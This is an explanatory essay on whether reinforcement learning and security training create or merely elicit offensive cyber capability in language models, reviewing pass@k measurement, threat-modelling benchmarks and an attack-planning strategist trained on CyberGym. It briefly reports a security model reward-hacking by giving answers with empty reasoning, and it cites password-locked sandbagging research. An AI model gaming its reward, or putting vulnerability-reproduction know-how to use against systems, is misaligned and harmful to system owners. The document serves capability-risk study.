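# Does training AI systems in adversarial reasoning create attack capability or only bring out what they already have?

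## The dispute and how elicitation can be told from creation

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and computer code. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, in which the model imitates worked examples, and then reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In mathematics, programming and computer security, a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded, so reinforcement learning can use a huge number of attempts without a human grader. Researchers who study one stage compare the model after that stage with the starting model, which has usually had some fine-tuning already.

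Adversarial reasoning means working out which weaknesses a system has and how, and in what order, an opponent could use them. Security engineers practise a structured form of it called threat modelling, in which they list what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and how, often using a checklist such as STRIDE. Some researchers want AI systems to learn this kind of reasoning. The worry is that a model that learns to anticipate attacks may also learn to carry them out. How serious that worry is depends largely on whether the training creates an ability to attack or only brings out one the model already gained in pretraining.

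Threat modelling relies on a habit of thought called the security mindset. Bruce Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset* illustrated it with a mail-order ant farm that came with no ants, only a card to fill in with an address. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. In his account, engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means "thinking about how things can be made to fail". He suspected that it is far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than this outlook. *Security Mindset*, an essay on lessons for AI safety by a practitioner with two decades in the field, reports similar trouble. The practitioner required developers to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing a way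 to misuse it, and still found the mindset hard to cultivate in most of them.

Ordinary care about reliability can miss failures that an adversary would find. A system that fails once in a billion random inputs is reliable enough for most purposes, but an opponent doesn't choose inputs at random. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, says that an adversary searches for the strange states the designer never imagined. MIRI's earlier *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* described adversarial thinking as a trait the institute looks for when hiring, because too many proposals for safe AI came from people who asked how a solution would work rather than how it would fail.

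An AI system with this outlook could review software, or plans for controlling other AI systems, for ways they could be abused. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a more urgent case for teaching it, starting from the observation that skilled attackers have been scarce, so most targets never faced an attack tailored to them. AI agents remove that protection, since an automated attack on thousands of targets is profitable even if it rarely works. Safeguards built into commercial models do not restrain an attacker who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. On this view, attackers will have the skill whatever developers decide, but it is still undecided whether defenders will have it too.

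### The argument that the training adds little risk

The reassuring position has three premises.

1. The attack knowledge is already in the pretraining data, which include vulnerability reports, security textbooks and published solutions to hacking competitions.
2. Training in adversarial reasoning supplies no new knowledge. It makes what the model has already learned easier to reach.
3. Other people could reach the same knowledge cheaply anyway, with better prompts, repeated attempts or a little fine-tuning of an open-weight model.

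It follows that teaching the skill adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

There is decent evidence that some latent abilities can be brought out by training very few parameters. In an experiment reported in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a modern model's parameters, recovered 95% of the gap. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) discuss what this distinction means for safety in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. People with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, but they would face a higher and more predictable barrier if the model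 had to be taught it.

The third premise matters more than it may seem to. Even if the first two are true of a model, outsiders cannot fine-tune it when its developer keeps the weights private, so any ability the developer's own training brings out becomes available to them for the first time. That training can therefore increase the risk even though the model already had the ability. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes drawn out latent abilities long after a model's release. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* starts from the related problem that simple prompting often fails to show everything a model can do.

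### The argument that the training adds a capability

The opposing position accepts that models have read a great deal about attacks. Its premises concern what it takes to carry one out.

1. An attack is a sequence of dependent actions. Someone has to find a weakness, choose an approach, act in the right order, notice when a step has failed and recover. Facts about attacks do not supply any of this.
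2. A starting model may manage each step separately and still almost never complete the sequence.
3. Training that rewards completed sequences can make them common, and this is an ability that nobody could have used before.
4. Many real targets allow one try, so reliability is a large part of what makes an attacker dangerous.

Teaching adversarial reasoning can therefore add attack capability even if every relevant fact was in the pretraining data.

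Arithmetic gives the second premise some support. A model that gets each of twenty steps right 90% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes the whole sequence about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the sequence about 82% of the time. A modest improvement per step, which might barely show up in a quiz on security knowledge, therefore makes the model nearly seven times as likely to finish.

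Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether language models that had learned two skills separately could combine them. Three models of one to two billion parameters learned to rotate a five-digit string by one place and to add three to its first digit. Each could then do either operation alone with near-perfect accuracy. But when given 150 problems that required a sequence of two to four operations mixing the two, none of the models solved any, even with 64 attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning left two of them at zero, because a model that never succeeds never earns a reward to learn from. When the models first saw 300 worked examples of mixed sequences, the same reinforcement learning brought them to between 87% and 99% accuracy on a single attempt. In this toy setting, then, the models had the component skills but could not combine them, and reinforcement learning needed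 some initial successes before it could teach them to.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic tasks in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, comparing the next moves of trained and untrained agents placed in identical situations. An agent here is a model that acts over many turns, for instance by running code and reading the result. The trained agent chose the better move in only 46.8% of situations on a coding task and 42.8% on a navigation game. After the researchers inserted a mistake, however, it chose better in about two thirds of cases. It also went on to finish the coding task after such a mistake 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the untrained agent. Training had improved recovery and persistence, which a test of knowledge would not measure.

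They also measured how probable the trained agent's behaviour was under the untrained model. Single actions were about as probable as the untrained model's own, but whole successful sequences were vastly less probable under the untrained model than under the trained one. This fits the second premise well. But the measurement covers every word of the agent's written reasoning, so a change of phrasing alone would widen the difference.

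### Attempts, help and the word "already"

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or light training. Creation means giving a model an ability that no reasonable amount of elicitation would have drawn from the starting model. The distinction depends on what counts as reasonable. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, since the model fails the task in both cases, and that training can produce the same improvement in both. The claim that a model could already do a task is definite only when someone states how many attempts the model had and what help it received.

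*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker can vary without outside help: the number of attempts, the number of turns per attempt, the prompt, the workflow around the model, and further training on the model's own successes. A developer who tests a model with one attempt and a short turn limit will find less ability than an attacker who can vary all five.

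For the number of attempts there is a standard measure. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers estimate it by making n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counting the c that succeed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures, so one minus the fraction is the chance that a random group contains at least one success. With 20 attempts and 2 successes, pass@5 is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its tasks.

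Two hypothetical models show how much the choice of k matters. Model A, the starting model, solves each of ten tasks with probability 0.1. Model B, the same model after training, solves seven of the tasks with probability 0.9 and never solves the other three.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Model A, before training | Model B, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 5 | 41% | 70% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
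| 20 | 88% | 70% |

Training seems to have multiplied the model's ability by six when measured at one attempt, but to have destroyed some of it when measured at twenty. Both readings are correct, and which one matters for risk depends on the attacker's situation. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own machine, from targets that keep track of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account after repeated failures. Against the first kind, model A is at least as dangerous as model B if the attacker can pay for the attempts. Against the second, k is effectively 1, so model B is far more dangerous.

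No finite number of failed attempts can show that an ability is absent rather than rare. A model that succeeds at a task with probability 0.0001 has only about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and an experimenter would need around 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. A thousand failures in a row are compatible with any success rate up to about 0.3%. In Qu's experiment, one of the three models, Gemma-3-1B, failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, yet reinforcement learning alone raised its single-attempt success rate to 48%. Qu went back to the training problems and found that the model had been able to solve 6 of 2,000 before this training, which appears to have been enough for reinforcement learning to work.

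At the other extreme, the measure becomes meaningless if k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, because random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and treat 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic.

Their study also opened the general debate over what reinforcement learning does, which has drawn mostly on tests in mathematics and code. Yue and colleagues found the pattern of models A and B in real systems. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but their starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds. They concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already produce. ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, challenged this conclusion. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for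 Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the project's case is that earlier experiments used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped too early, and that longer training on novel problems does extend what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) partly accepts both positions, holding that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. More recent measurements on single-answer problems tend to support Yue and colleagues. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that training raised a model's score on competition mathematics from 10.26% to 19.77% at one attempt, but at 256 attempts the model scored 61.64% before training and 61.40% after. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released models, including a later ProRL model, with their starting models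 and found that problems newly within reach added at most 2.1 percentage points. The results differ for agents that act over many turns. In November 2026 Zhu and colleagues reported that trained agents stay ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grows, though the lead shrinks or even reverses when the agent has few turns. This result is the closest to the present dispute because breaking into a computer system takes many turns.

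### Four tests

No single measurement can show whether a given gain is elicitation or creation. Four kinds of evidence help, and the cases in later sections provide different amounts of each.

The most direct test is the starting model's pass@k at a large k. If the starting model solves a task in some of its attempts, training has made success more frequent, and the case for elicitation is strong. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next word, and that reinforcement learning had "fixed". Before that training, the model solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each. A result of zero is weaker evidence, for the reasons just given, and it means little if the researchers made only a few attempts. Lucky guesses can also inflate the score in mathematics,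 where a wrong argument may end in the right number. This is less of a problem in security tasks, because a model is unlikely to find a hidden string or gain unauthorised access by luck.

Transfer to withheld tasks is harder to interpret. If a gain stays within the kinds of task the model practised, the model may have learned those tasks and little else. If the gain spreads to kinds of task that the training left out, the training cannot have supplied the specific knowledge those tasks need, so the model must have had it beforehand. In Yang's comparison, the twenty models had trained on competition mathematics, with little or no physics in most of the training mixes that their developers disclosed. All sixteen whose starting models already had room to finish their answers became more reliable at physics, using knowledge they had before the training. Transfer alone cannot show whether the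 added reliability was brought out or is a new general skill of working carefully. Wide transfer matters for risk in either case, because harmless-looking exercises can improve performance on harmful tasks.

A third kind of evidence is how much training the gain required. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring this by excess description length. For each training example, they take the model's loss (its prediction error, in bits) when it first sees the example, and subtract the finished model's loss on a new example of the same kind. The sum over all examples estimates how much usable information the model absorbed. Suppose two models both start at a loss of 3 bits per example and end at 1. If the first gets there after 5 examples, it has absorbed about 10 bits. If the second improves steadily over 500 examples, it has absorbed about 500. Their final scores are the same, but the first looks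 like a model that needed only a hint about which of its skills to use, and the second like one that had to learn the skill. In their experiments, teaching a model multiplication beforehand in a different notation cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and most published training runs don't report a comparable measure, so in practice one has to use the number of examples, the number of training steps or the amount of computation. These are rough substitutes, since an inefficient method can use a lot of computation to bring out an ability the model already had.

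Last, it matters whether new information came in from outside. A model trained with a pass-or-fail reward learns only whether it succeeded, while a worked solution from a human expert or a stronger model also shows the method. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts they tried, while models trained by reinforcement learning alone did not. Similarly, Qu's toy models that had never learned the second of the two operations scored zero both before and after reinforcement learning, and improved only after they were given worked examples that used it. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments because it makes it harder to tell whether the risk came from the model or the external source. Agents that train by acting on live software fall somewhere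 in between, because they are given no solutions but every error message they read is information the starting model did not have.

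## Whether security training improves threat modelling

Threat modelling is the easiest part of adversarial reasoning to test safely, because the test doesn't require attacking anything. If training on security material creates adversarial skill, it should improve threat modelling at least somewhat.

### STRIDE

STRIDE is named for the initials of six kinds of threat. The table pairs the definitions in Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* with hypothetical examples from a public library's website, where readers reserve and renew books.

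| Category | Meaning | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Someone logs in as another reader |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the return date of a loan |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A reader denies borrowing a book, and the library has no record to settle the matter |
| Information disclosure | Leaking private data | A stranger sees what a reader has borrowed |
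| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | So many requests arrive that nobody can open the catalogue |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A reader's account can cancel fines, which only librarians should do |

Engineers start from a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters a system, where it is stored and how it moves between the parts. For each part, they ask whether a threat from any of the six categories could occur there. Microsoft used to ask its developers to brainstorm instead, and found that they did much better with some structure. The categories overlap. For example, someone who logs in as another reader can also see that reader's loans, which is both spoofing and information disclosure.

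### Security-trained models against general ones

Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested whether further training on technical text makes a model better at STRIDE. They used eight models with one to eight billion parameters, all from Meta's Llama 3 family or built on it. Four were general models, three had further training on telecommunications text, and one, Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, had further training on cybersecurity text.

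The researchers gave each model short descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked it to label each threat with the STRIDE categories that applied. They varied whether the prompt included four solved examples and whether it followed the model's usual chat format. They also compared the model's single most likely answer with the labels that appeared in at least half of ten sampled answers. There were 52 configurations in all.

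Six threats and six categories give 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the answer key has 14 labels that apply. The researchers scored each configuration by F1, which falls both when a model misses a correct label and when it adds a wrong one:

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + wrong labels + missed labels)

They then multiplied F1 by the share of usable answers to get the penalised F1 score, because some models replied with invented categories, computer code or nothing at all.

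Security training did not consistently improve scores. The best score, 68.75%, came from the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four examples in the prompt. It found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones. Foundation-Sec, which Cisco built from the same version of Llama, reached 62.86% at best when giving its single most likely answer. It found the same number of correct labels but added 10 wrong ones, so the gap between the two models is only three labels. With ten sampled answers, the best usable configurations of both models scored 64.71%. The larger telecommunications model did worse than its general counterpart in every comparison, while results for the smaller ones were mixed.

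None of these scores is high. A model that selected all six categories for every threat would find all 14 correct labels, add 22 wrong ones and score 56%. Only 8 of the 52 configurations beat that. All eight used eight-billion-parameter models with examples in the prompt, and six used a general model. Adding the examples raised the average score by 8.89 points across the four configurations of Llama 3.1 and Foundation-Sec that gave a single answer, a larger gain than security training produced anywhere in that group.

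Pourhanifeh and colleagues suggest that such training has diminishing returns because the general model already learned much about security and telecommunications in pretraining. This is the first premise of the reassuring argument. But they also suggest that sorting threats requires reasoning about consequences, which reading more security text may not teach. The two explanations are compatible, and the low scores make the second hard to dismiss. None of the models had trained on STRIDE, so the study tests the value of additional security knowledge and provides little evidence about training in adversarial reasoning.

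Six threats are also very few, and disagreement over a handful of labels could change the ranking. In an earlier study of the same six threats, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) acknowledged that the answer key's labels may not be the only valid ones. One threat involves an attacker impersonating the part of the network that registers phones. All five commercial models in that study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, called this spoofing, whatever the prompt. The key lists only information disclosure, because it is written from the phone owner's point of view, so it is hard to call the models' answer a mistake. A more convincing weakness is that the models rarely followed a threat through to its consequences. Almost all of them labelled eavesdropping on an internal link only as information disclosure, although an eavesdropper who replays the captured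 traffic can also spoof and tamper.

Perhaps most importantly, the models in both studies had to classify threats they were given, whereas a threat modeller, like an attacker, first has to notice that a threat exists.

### Training on the task itself

In *ThreatModeling-LLM*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on threat modelling. They prepared descriptions of 50 banking systems, using 40 for training and 10 for testing. The model had to list the threats to each system, propose countermeasures and give the matching codes from NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30 passes over the training examples. They also had another model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, keeping the versions that scored better. According to the abstract, accuracy rose from 0.36 for the pretrained model to 0.69 with both methods.

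Accuracy here is the number of control codes in both the model's answer and the key, divided by the number in either. If each list has ten codes and eight match, accuracy is 8/12, or about 0.67. This doesn't measure how many threats the model found, so the gain from 40 examples is less impressive than it may seem.

The starting point is also unclear. The results section reports an accuracy of 0.36 after fine-tuning alone and 0.40 with the better prompt alone. Elsewhere in the same section, the fine-tuned model's accuracy is above 0.6 and its recall, the share of the key's codes that it found, is near 0.5. These last two figures cannot both be right, because accuracy can never exceed recall under these definitions. The combined score of 0.69 may well be sound, but it is uncertain how much fine-tuning contributed.

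A good deal of the gain probably came from learning what kind of answer the researchers expected. A better prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, the other model in the study, from 0.17 to 0.40 without teaching it anything new about banking. The choice of codes is also partly a matter of convention. Wu and colleagues give the example of data tampering, for which either of two controls can be appropriate, one protecting the boundary of the system and the other protecting data in transit. Experts decided which one belonged in the answer key, so a model that chose the other lost marks for a sensible answer. Training on the same 40 examples 30 times would help a model learn the experts' preferences.

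The wording of the answers, meanwhile, hardly changed. Its similarity to the answer key rose from 0.944 to 0.979, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such measures tend to give high scores to any two texts on the same subject, so the small change could reflect a real improvement in the threats identified. Counting the threats separately would have helped, as would giving the untrained model the experts' rules for choosing codes to see how much of the gap remained.

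### What reinforcement learning added to a security model

The same difficulty arises with a newer member of the Foundation-Sec family, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cisco made it. The company had already continued Llama's pretraining on 8 billion tokens (word fragments) of security text. That is only about 0.05% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained the Llama 3 models, so modest gains would not be surprising.

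The researchers then fine-tuned this base model on about two million worked examples, which they generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over a quarter of the examples were about security, and about a third were about mathematics and programming. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on questions about security, mathematics and following instructions. The model wrote five answers to each question, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers tested the model before and after reinforcement learning, so the results show what it added. The table gives some of these results, with the changes as Yang and colleagues report them.

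| Test | Task | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM | Match a reported vulnerability to its type of weakness | 69.5% | 75.3% | +5.8 |
| CTIBench-ATE | Name the attack techniques that a text describes | 39.4% | 49.1% | +9.7 |
| CTI-Reasoning | Answer security questions that take several steps | 44.0% | 41.1% | −2.9 |
| MMLU-Security | Answer general security questions | 80.6% | 78.2% | −2.4 |
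| IFEval | Follow precise instructions about the answer | 71.0% | 83.7% | +12.7 |
| HotpotQA | Answer general questions using several documents | 9.6% | 54.8% | +45.1 |

By far the largest gain was on HotpotQA, a test unrelated to security that the training did not target. Yang and colleagues attribute the low starting score mainly to poor instruction-following rather than missing knowledge. Their comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supports this, since that model scores 54.1% on the same test without any security training, and reinforcement learning brought the security model back to about that level. HotpotQA compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer, so a model can find the right fact and still score badly if its reply is long. The 45-point gain therefore looks much more like the elicitation of existing ability than the creation of new ability.

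The smaller gains on the two threat-intelligence tests are harder to explain this way. Format does matter in these tests, because the grading program reads only the last line of the reply, and DeepHat, a rival security model, lost many marks by putting its answers elsewhere. But the security quizzes used the same rule, and scores on them barely rose or even fell. If reinforcement learning had only taught the model where to put its answer, the quiz scores should have improved too.

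It is more likely that the model became somewhat better at the kinds of security task it had practised. It also gained 6.0 points at matching recently published vulnerabilities to types of weakness, so it had not simply memorised old cases. The improvement seems narrow, though. On CTI-Reasoning, the test closest to working through a security problem, the model did slightly worse, but the difference is about six of 200 questions and may be chance. The gain in naming attack techniques was measured on a test with only 60 items.

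In early runs by Yang and colleagues, the model also learned to give correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, sometimes writing just "No" in the space provided. The researchers had to add a penalty to stop it. At least some of the rewarded answers evidently did not depend on any written reasoning, which makes the value of that reasoning doubtful.

The earlier stages of training may have contributed more than reinforcement learning did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 53.1% at matching vulnerabilities to weaknesses and 13.2% at naming attack techniques, while the security model scored 69.5% and 39.4% before reinforcement learning. Those earlier stages supplied new information through security text and examples written by a stronger model, so some of this gain may be new knowledge. This remains uncertain because the report includes no pass@k scores for the general model. In any case,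 recognising an attack technique in a written report is several steps away from finding a weakness in a system.

### A new circuit or an old one

Test scores cannot show whether security training gave a model new internal mechanisms or adjusted existing ones, so Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, looked inside two models. Fetterman, who works at Cisco's threat research group Talos, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct on the defensive task of deciding whether a script in PowerShell, a language for administering Windows computers, is malicious. Many commands in malware also appear in ordinary administrators' scripts. Fetterman therefore paired malicious and harmless scripts that share a suspicious-looking command, making 293 pairs, so that a model could not succeed just by spotting the command.

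Language models process text in successive layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Fetterman intervened on these heads in two ways:

- Patching replaces a head's internal signal for one script with its signal for the other script in the pair. If the verdict shifts, that signal is enough to influence it.
- Ablation disables a head. If the verdict weakens, the model was relying on that head.

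A small set of components that passes both tests is a circuit for the task.

In Foundation-Sec, the strongest route ran through four heads in layer 12 (of 32). Patching them removed about 81% of the average margin in favour of the malicious verdict and reversed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Llama had the same broad structure, with the same important head at the very start and the same later layer, but different heads dominated in that layer and the route was spread over more of them. Fetterman concludes that security training concentrated a route Llama already had and added associations between particular command names and the verdict, rather than building a new detector.

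This is the most direct evidence in the section that security training can work by reshaping something the model inherited. Cisco had trained Foundation-Sec for security knowledge in general, not for this task, so the comparison tests what broad security training does to a specific skill. But the study was unlikely to reveal a new ability, because Fetterman kept only pairs in which both models classified both scripts correctly before any intervention. This excluded scripts that Foundation-Sec could judge and Llama could not, which would have been the best place to look for new mechanisms. There may not have been many of them anyway. On a subset of 74 pairs, Llama was already right 95.3% of the time and Foundation-Sec 100%. The improvement came from fewer false alarms about harmless scripts.

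The finding covers one pair of models and one yes-or-no judgement, with scripts from seven families of commands. Patching never reversed the verdict in the smallest family, which has seven pairs. The result is weak evidence about models that plan and act over many turns. Even a model that reuses all its old components might combine them in a way it could not before, as Qu's toy models did after further training.

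### Frontier models without special training

Apart from the commercial models in the earlier Carleton study, the models discussed so far in this section are small. If frontier models can already do threat modelling well, special training has less capability to create.

By May 2025, some general-purpose models were good at identifying the broad kind of threat to a system, but much less reliable at identifying the specific technique an attacker would use. In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) gave models the code that defines 100 cloud computing systems and compared their threat models with those of human experts. Without any examples, GPT-4.1 scored 95.1% recall on STRIDE and Gemini 2.5 Pro 96.2%, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 56.8%. Recall doesn't fall when a model lists too much, and STRIDE has only six categories, so a long list will cover most of them. On ATT&CK,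 a far more detailed catalogue of attackers' techniques, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 44.3% and 45.9%.

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap between strong and weak models. The models had to write a security report on a piece of software, including at least five documented threats with their STRIDE categories. GPT-5-mini met all the criteria, while open-source models usually fell short of the minimum.

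A harder test is whether a model can predict weaknesses that actually exist. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications deliberately built with flaws for security staff to practise on. A cloud application had 7 known vulnerabilities, and a mock bank had 63. The researchers, at Blekinge Institute of Technology and Ericsson, gave GPT-5 diagrams and descriptions of the systems, but not the list of flaws. Their software also gave the model reference material on kinds of threat and checked its output. An expert then judged whether each known vulnerability matched a threat the model had described.

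On the mock bank, GPT-5 covered 46 of the 63 vulnerabilities when it had only the data-flow diagram. It covered 58 when it had more documentation and the results of two configurations were combined. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed rules to a diagram, covered 35. GPT-5 in its best configurations found all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer-support system, all of which the Microsoft tool missed. Across both applications, GPT-5 covered at best 65 of 70 vulnerabilities, compared with 39 for the Microsoft tool.

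Adamov and colleagues counted only the vulnerabilities that the model covered, so a long list of irrelevant threats would not have lowered its score. Comparing two combined configurations with a single run of the Microsoft tool also favours GPT-5. Both applications are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise a familiar design. Even so, 46 out of 63 from a diagram is a strong result for a model that the researchers had not trained.

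GPT-5 may not have learned this in pretraining, since OpenAI trained it extensively afterwards and outsiders do not know how much of that training involved security. Still, the result suggests that a developer who now teaches a frontier model to list threats is adding to a skill it largely has. Teaching it to choose among those threats and turn them into a workable plan of attack could be different, because a model can score full marks for coverage without working out what an attacker should do first.

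## Training only the part that plans the attack

An attacker with a list of possible weaknesses still has to decide which to try first, and how. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model, the strategist, to make that decision and write a short plan. A second model, the executor, reads the code, runs commands and tests the result. The executor's parameters stay frozen, so if the pair succeeds more often after training, the improvement must come from better plans rather than better use of tools. It is harder to say whether better plans amount to a new ability to attack.

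### CyberGym

The tasks came from CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The researchers collected them from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs to find flaws. All are memory errors, such as reading past the end of a stored block of data, and the projects' developers had already fixed them.

In the standard setting, an agent receives the source code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. To reproduce the vulnerability, it must construct an input that makes the program crash because of that flaw. The input passes an automatic check if it crashes the unfixed version but not the fixed one.

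Reproduction is therefore only part of an attack. The agent does not have to discover that a flaw exists, and causing a crash is not enough to take control of a computer. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark for working attacks, classifies CyberGym as a benchmark that does not test exploitation. CyberGym's tasks are still demanding. Half of the codebases have more than 387,000 lines, and Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a publicly reported vulnerability. Their best result in 2025 was 22.0%, from GPT-5. By August 2026, the security company TrendAI (2026) had reached 97% with a system that combines seven models.

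The automatic check can pass an input that triggers the wrong flaw if developers also fixed that flaw between the two versions. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of the tasks, such as a description that points to the wrong flaw. When they required the inputs from one run of the model GLM-5.3 to trigger the intended flaw, the run's score fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. CyberGym scores may therefore be several points too high, although comparisons between systems on the same tasks should be less affected.

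### The strategist, the executor and the records

Each attempt in Mastermind has four steps.

1. The software retrieves its records of earlier attempts at the same task, including the plans and how far each one got. There are none on the first attempt.
2. The strategist reads the task and the records, then writes a plan of at most 2,000 tokens. The plan covers where to look in the code, what kind of input to build and how to check it.
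3. The executor has 15 minutes to carry out the plan.
4. CyberGym tests the resulting input, and the software adds the outcome to the records.

The cycle repeats until the pair succeeds or has used eight attempts. The strategist was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. Du and colleagues trained it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini as the executor. Without training it further, they then paired it with GPT-5.5 and with GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu.

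The researchers first trained the strategist with supervised fine-tuning on runs they had collected from two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Each example paired the records so far with the agent's next plan, so the strategist learned to change its plan after a failure. They then used reinforcement learning with a modified form of group-relative policy optimisation.

This algorithm comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the group. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push depends on the answer's advantage:

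advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Older methods usually train a second model to predict how well an answer should score. The group average makes that model unnecessary.

Du and colleagues adapted the algorithm in three ways. First, it compares plans instead of complete attempts. The strategist writes 16 plans for each training task, the executor carries out each one separately, and training applies only to the text of the plan. A plan is usually about 1,000 tokens, while a complete attempt by GPT-5.5 averages about 211,000, so this greatly reduces the text the algorithm has to learn from.

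Second, the researchers split the 16 plans into two groups of eight and used a different starting hint for each plan in a group, such as to avoid the most obvious explanation. Without these hints, the strategist tended to propose the same idea repeatedly, which would leave little to compare.

Third, a plan earns partial credit for the furthest milestone the executor reaches.

| Furthest milestone | Points | Reward after taking log(1 + points) |
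|---|---|---|
| No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 |
| Found the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Built an input | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Submitted the input | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| CyberGym accepted the input | 4 | 1.61 |
| The program ran but did not crash | 5.5 | 1.87 |
| Caused the wrong crash | 8 | 2.20 |
| Reproduced the vulnerability | 12 | 2.57 |

The reward also includes a small bonus for brevity and a penalty for invalid or timed-out attempts. Partial credit addresses the problem that Qu's toy models ran into, where a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If all eight plans in a group fail but one leads to a crash, that plan still scores above the average. But partial credit also weakens the incentive to finish. Du and colleagues chose the points so that full reproduction would dominate, but taking the logarithm removes much of that advantage. Moving from the wrong crash to the right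 one adds 0.37 to the reward, slightly less than finding the vulnerable code does.

### What the training added

Du and colleagues trained on 260 tasks and tested on 200 others. The table gives the share of test tasks that each system solved within eight attempts.

| Executor | No strategist, no records | No strategist, with records | Untrained strategist, with records | Trained strategist, with records |
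|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 42.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.0% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5% | 67.0% | 58.5% | 71.0% |

Training the strategist added between 12 and 15 points with every executor, including the two it had not been paired with before, so its plans were evidently not just tailored to GPT-5.4 mini.

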